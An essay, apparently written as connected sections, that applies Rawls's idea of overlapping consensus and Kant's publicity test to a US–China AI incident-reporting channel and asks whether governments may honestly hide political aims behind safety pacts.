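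### How a truce can turn into agreement on principle

The philosopher John Rawls explained in *Political Liberalism* (1993) how people might come to support on principle an arrangement they had first accepted out of necessity. His earlier paper *The Idea of an Overlapping Consensus* (1987) makes a version of the same argument and uses a treaty between rival states as the typical example of a modus vivendi. Either state might break the treaty if circumstances changed.

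Rawls's main example was religious toleration. In the sixteenth century, Catholics and Protestants both thought that a ruler should uphold the true faith and suppress heresy. They might tolerate each other while neither could win, but either side would have stopped if it became dominant. Rawls used the term "overlapping consensus" for cases where people with different religions and philosophies support the same political principles, each for their own moral reasons. They would keep to those principles even if their own group became dominant, which distinguishes such a consensus from a truce.

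The change takes generations. People first accept toleration reluctantly, because the alternative is civil war. In Rawls's 1993 version, they then come to agree on basic political rights and democratic procedures, and only later on deeper principles of justice. Most people's beliefs are loose enough that they can live with the new rules without working out how the rules fit with everything else they believe. Because the rules put basic rights beyond political bargaining, losing an election becomes less frightening. People begin to trust others when they see them keeping the rules with what Rawls called "evident intention". If they later find that their religion conflicts with toleration, they may revise the religion. Rawls suggested that it is hard to believe people are damned after cooperating with them on fair terms for a long time.

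### Does this work between states?

Much of what drives the process inside a country is missing between countries. A constitution affects how millions of people vote, worship and deal with the courts throughout their lives, while an AI incident channel would affect a small number of officials. Rawls also began with a society whose institutions already met liberal principles, even if people accepted them grudgingly. The United States and China share no such institutions.

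More modestly, officials who run the channel might come to think it wrong to hide a dangerous failure from the people it could hurt. This would be a shared principle, though a narrow one. To check for it, we could use Rawls's way of telling a consensus from a truce and ask whether a country that had gained a decisive lead in AI would still send warnings. Bessent said in May 2026 that the talks would probably not be happening if China were ahead, which suggests that he, at least, thought of them as a truce.

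In *The Law of Peoples* (1999), Rawls thought that trust could grow between societies that kept fair rules and could see one another doing so, a process he called "moral learning". But he expected it only among liberal societies and those he called "decent". A decent society may lack free elections, but it is not aggressive, respects basic human rights and gives dissenters a real hearing. He thought peace between states that are neither liberal nor decent was at best a modus vivendi. China's mass internment of Uyghurs makes it hard to count China as decent, so Rawls's theory gives little reason to expect an AI pact with China to lead to shared principles.

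Hidden aims would make even this limited trust less likely, because trust grows when a government's intentions are clear to the other side.

Rawls hoped that decent societies would become liberal, and Williams (2021), in *Beyond Democracy Promotion*, quotes his view that a decent society treated with respect "may be more likely, over time, to recognize the advantages of liberal institutions". Rawls published this hope and allowed private citizens to raise money to encourage such change, but he did not want governments to pay decent societies to liberalise. Drawing on the philosopher David Reidy, Williams explains that such payments fail to respect a society's members as people who can reform it themselves. *Liberal Foreign Policy and the Ideal of Fair Social Cooperation* argues instead that decent societies are not fair to their own members, so liberal governments need not always hold back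 from economic incentives. Either way, an open payment deceives nobody, because the other government knows what the money is for.

### Kant's publicity test

Kant's *Perpetual Peace* (1795) begins with rules for states that want lasting peace. One forbids treaties in which a government secretly reserves grounds for a future war, because it would be signing in bad faith. Another forbids interfering by force with another state's constitution. Neither rule quite covers a government that secretly hopes the other side will liberalise, because that hope is not a ground for war and does not involve force.

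Kant gives a more general test in an appendix to the essay. Actions that affect other people's rights are "unjust if their maxim is not consistent with publicity". A maxim is the rule on which someone acts, and it is unjust if announcing it would defeat its purpose because everyone it threatened would resist. He gives the example of a ruler who thinks he may break a promise whenever the state's survival seems to require it. If the ruler said so, other states would avoid alliances with him.

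A rule can pass the test and still be unjust, because a very powerful state can announce an unjust plan and carry it out anyway.

One example is the US–China incident channel, which Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026) describes as a way to communicate about AI-related incidents. The table lists three rules Washington might follow in using it. There is no evidence that Washington follows the last one.

| Washington's rule | What would happen if it announced the rule | Result |
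|---|---|---|
| Warn Beijing about dangerous failures and expect the same in return | Each side would know how to use the warnings | Passes |
| Do this, and hope that the habit of openness spreads | Beijing might limit contact, but warnings could continue | Probably passes |
| Do this, but also use meetings to recruit critics of one-party rule, while denying it | Beijing would cancel the meetings or send only security officers | Fails |

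The plain safety rule more than passes Kant's publicity test. Kant added that rules which *need* publicity to succeed are consistent with both politics and justice. A warning system is a good example, because a warning is of little use unless the recipient knows why it was sent.

The open hope is a less certain case, because Beijing might leave the pact if Washington announced that hope. A defender could reply that Beijing would be protecting the party's power, not anyone's rights. Kant might not have accepted that reply. He thought that a tyrant suffers no injustice in being deposed. Yet when he applied his test to rebellion against a tyrant, he concluded that rebellion was unjust because rebels could not announce their plans in advance. Few people today would accept that conclusion.

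The test also seems to condemn harmless secrets. A buyer who announces the highest price she will pay defeats her own purpose, but she does nothing unjust by keeping it to herself. A sensible repair is to ask whether the general practice could be public, even if the details of each case are not. Sellers know that buyers have a limit, and markets still work. Similarly, governments know that other governments hope to change them, so a private hope passes. But a hidden plan to use a safety pact as cover for political work fails even this more lenient version, because nobody would trust safety pacts if everyone knew that governments used them this way.

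Some American experts already state a wider aim openly. The full title of *Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026), an article for the Institute for Security and Technology, an American non-profit, includes the words "Washington and Beijing need a habit of talking". A habit of talking is more than a single warning requires, but an official could announce that aim without undermining it.

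### Was European integration dishonest?

The political scientist Giandomenico Majone made the best-known charge of this kind in *Dilemmas of European Integration* (2005). He argued that European leaders had pursued political integration under cover of economic measures and had presented citizens with results that were hard to reverse, a strategy he called "integration by stealth". If the strategy worked only because leaders avoided asking voters about the final goal, it would fail Kant's test.

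The leaders' defenders can point out that the goal was never secret. Schuman's declaration of May 1950 described the coal and steel plan as a first step towards a European federation, and the Treaty of Rome referred to an "ever closer union". National parliaments ratified each treaty and could refuse, as France's did with the defence community in 1954. Danish voters rejected the Maastricht Treaty, which created the European Union, in 1992. They approved it the next year, after Denmark had won exemptions from the single currency and other parts of the treaty.

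The defence is weaker for what happened between treaties. No parliament voted on the European Court's 1964 ruling on the precedence of Community law. In 1971, the British government promised in a white paper on joining the Community that there was "no question of any erosion of essential national sovereignty". The word "essential" may make that sentence strictly true, but many readers would have understood the sentence to mean that Parliament would lose no important power. If ministers intended them to, it was deceptive even if true.

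Ratification by a parliament may also be too low a standard. In a note in *The Law of Peoples*, Rawls says that if European democracies wanted to merge into one society, each would have to hold a vote after thorough discussion. Most European treaties did not go to a referendum, though none went as far as a merger.

Majone's charge is therefore stronger against the method than against the aim. Leaders announced their goal but were often less clear about how much each step would commit people to. Similarly, a sentence about friendship in the preamble to an AI pact would not excuse hiding a working group's purpose. The incident channel cannot even be defended on the ground that it was ratified. Economic officials discussed early warnings at meetings in New York before the September summit, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *US, China agree to open AI incident reporting channel*, and the two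 governments then announced the channel without a vote in either legislature.

### Why not let diplomats keep their secrets?

Diplomats assume that the other side has mixed motives. Carson describes two "hardened" negotiators who routinely misstate the lowest price they would accept, and each knows that the other does this. Neither guarantees that these statements are true, so by his definition neither is lying. Keeping quiet about a political hope is milder than misstating a price. Arden also breaks no commitment if Belmar happens to change, because a hope is not a promise. And it is hard to say that the two countries should be fully candid if that would lose them a pact that could prevent a deadly accident.

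This is a convincing defence of private hopes, but a much weaker defence of a hidden plan, because states need to trust each other's incident reports more than they trust each other's bargaining positions. If Arden warns that a runaway model is attacking port networks, Belmar may have minutes to decide whether to act. If Belmar has discovered that Arden lied about the purpose of the workshops, it has a reason to doubt the warning too.

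Iraq had long accused the United Nations commission that searched it for banned weapons in the 1990s of spying. In late 1998 the US Congress made the removal of Saddam Hussein official policy, and that December the inspectors left Iraq shortly before American and British air strikes. In January 1999 American officials told reporters that US intelligence had used the commission's work as cover for eavesdropping in Iraq, which gave Iraq's accusations support they had lacked. The UN replaced the commission in December 1999. Iraq had also been obstructing inspections, so the spying was not the only cause of the commission's end.

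Public health offers better evidence of the harm deception can do. In 2011 the CIA used a vaccination campaign in the Pakistani city of Abbottabad as cover in its search for Osama bin Laden. *In Vaccines We Trust?* (2022), by Monica Martinez-Bravo and Andreas Stegmann, found that after the story came out, vaccination rates fell by 23% to 39% in districts with strong support for Islamist parties, compared with districts with weaker support. The CIA wasn't trying to change Pakistani politics, but parents who learned of the deception still became less willing to have their children vaccinated.

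A secret plan to change a country's values would also have to stay secret for a very long time. If there is a 5% chance each year that someone exposes it, it has about a 21% chance (0.95^30) of staying secret for 30 years. American administrations change, former officials write memoirs, and Congress holds hearings, so 5% may be too low.

### Chinese hopes

The same standard applies to Beijing. Chinese officials may foresee, and may hope, that countries which adopt Chinese AI models will get used to the models' limits on political speech. Neither attitude deceives anyone. China also promotes its views on national sovereignty in public, so other governments can argue with them.

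Chinese negotiators would deceive nobody by openly asking for the incident channel to cover threats to "social stability". They would be deceptive if they said the phrase meant only blackouts and panics while planning to use it to justify censorship.

The Chinese safety benchmark with a "sensitive politics" category is a less clear case. The full test lists the category openly, but someone who sees only the average score might be misled. Whether that would be deception depends on the designers' intent, and there is no public evidence that they meant to mislead anyone.

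A hidden Chinese aim would be harder for outsiders to discover than a hidden American one. Bessent spoke openly about spreading American values through AI rules, which was unhelpful but not deceptive. In 2015 a Chinese court sentenced the journalist Gao Yu to seven years in prison, later reduced to five by a higher court, for allegedly leaking Document No. 9, the party's notice on Western political influence. Each government has good reason to judge a proposed clause by what it would do, rather than by what the other says about its motives. A clause that would improve safety only if the other country's politics changed probably has a political purpose, whichever government proposed it.
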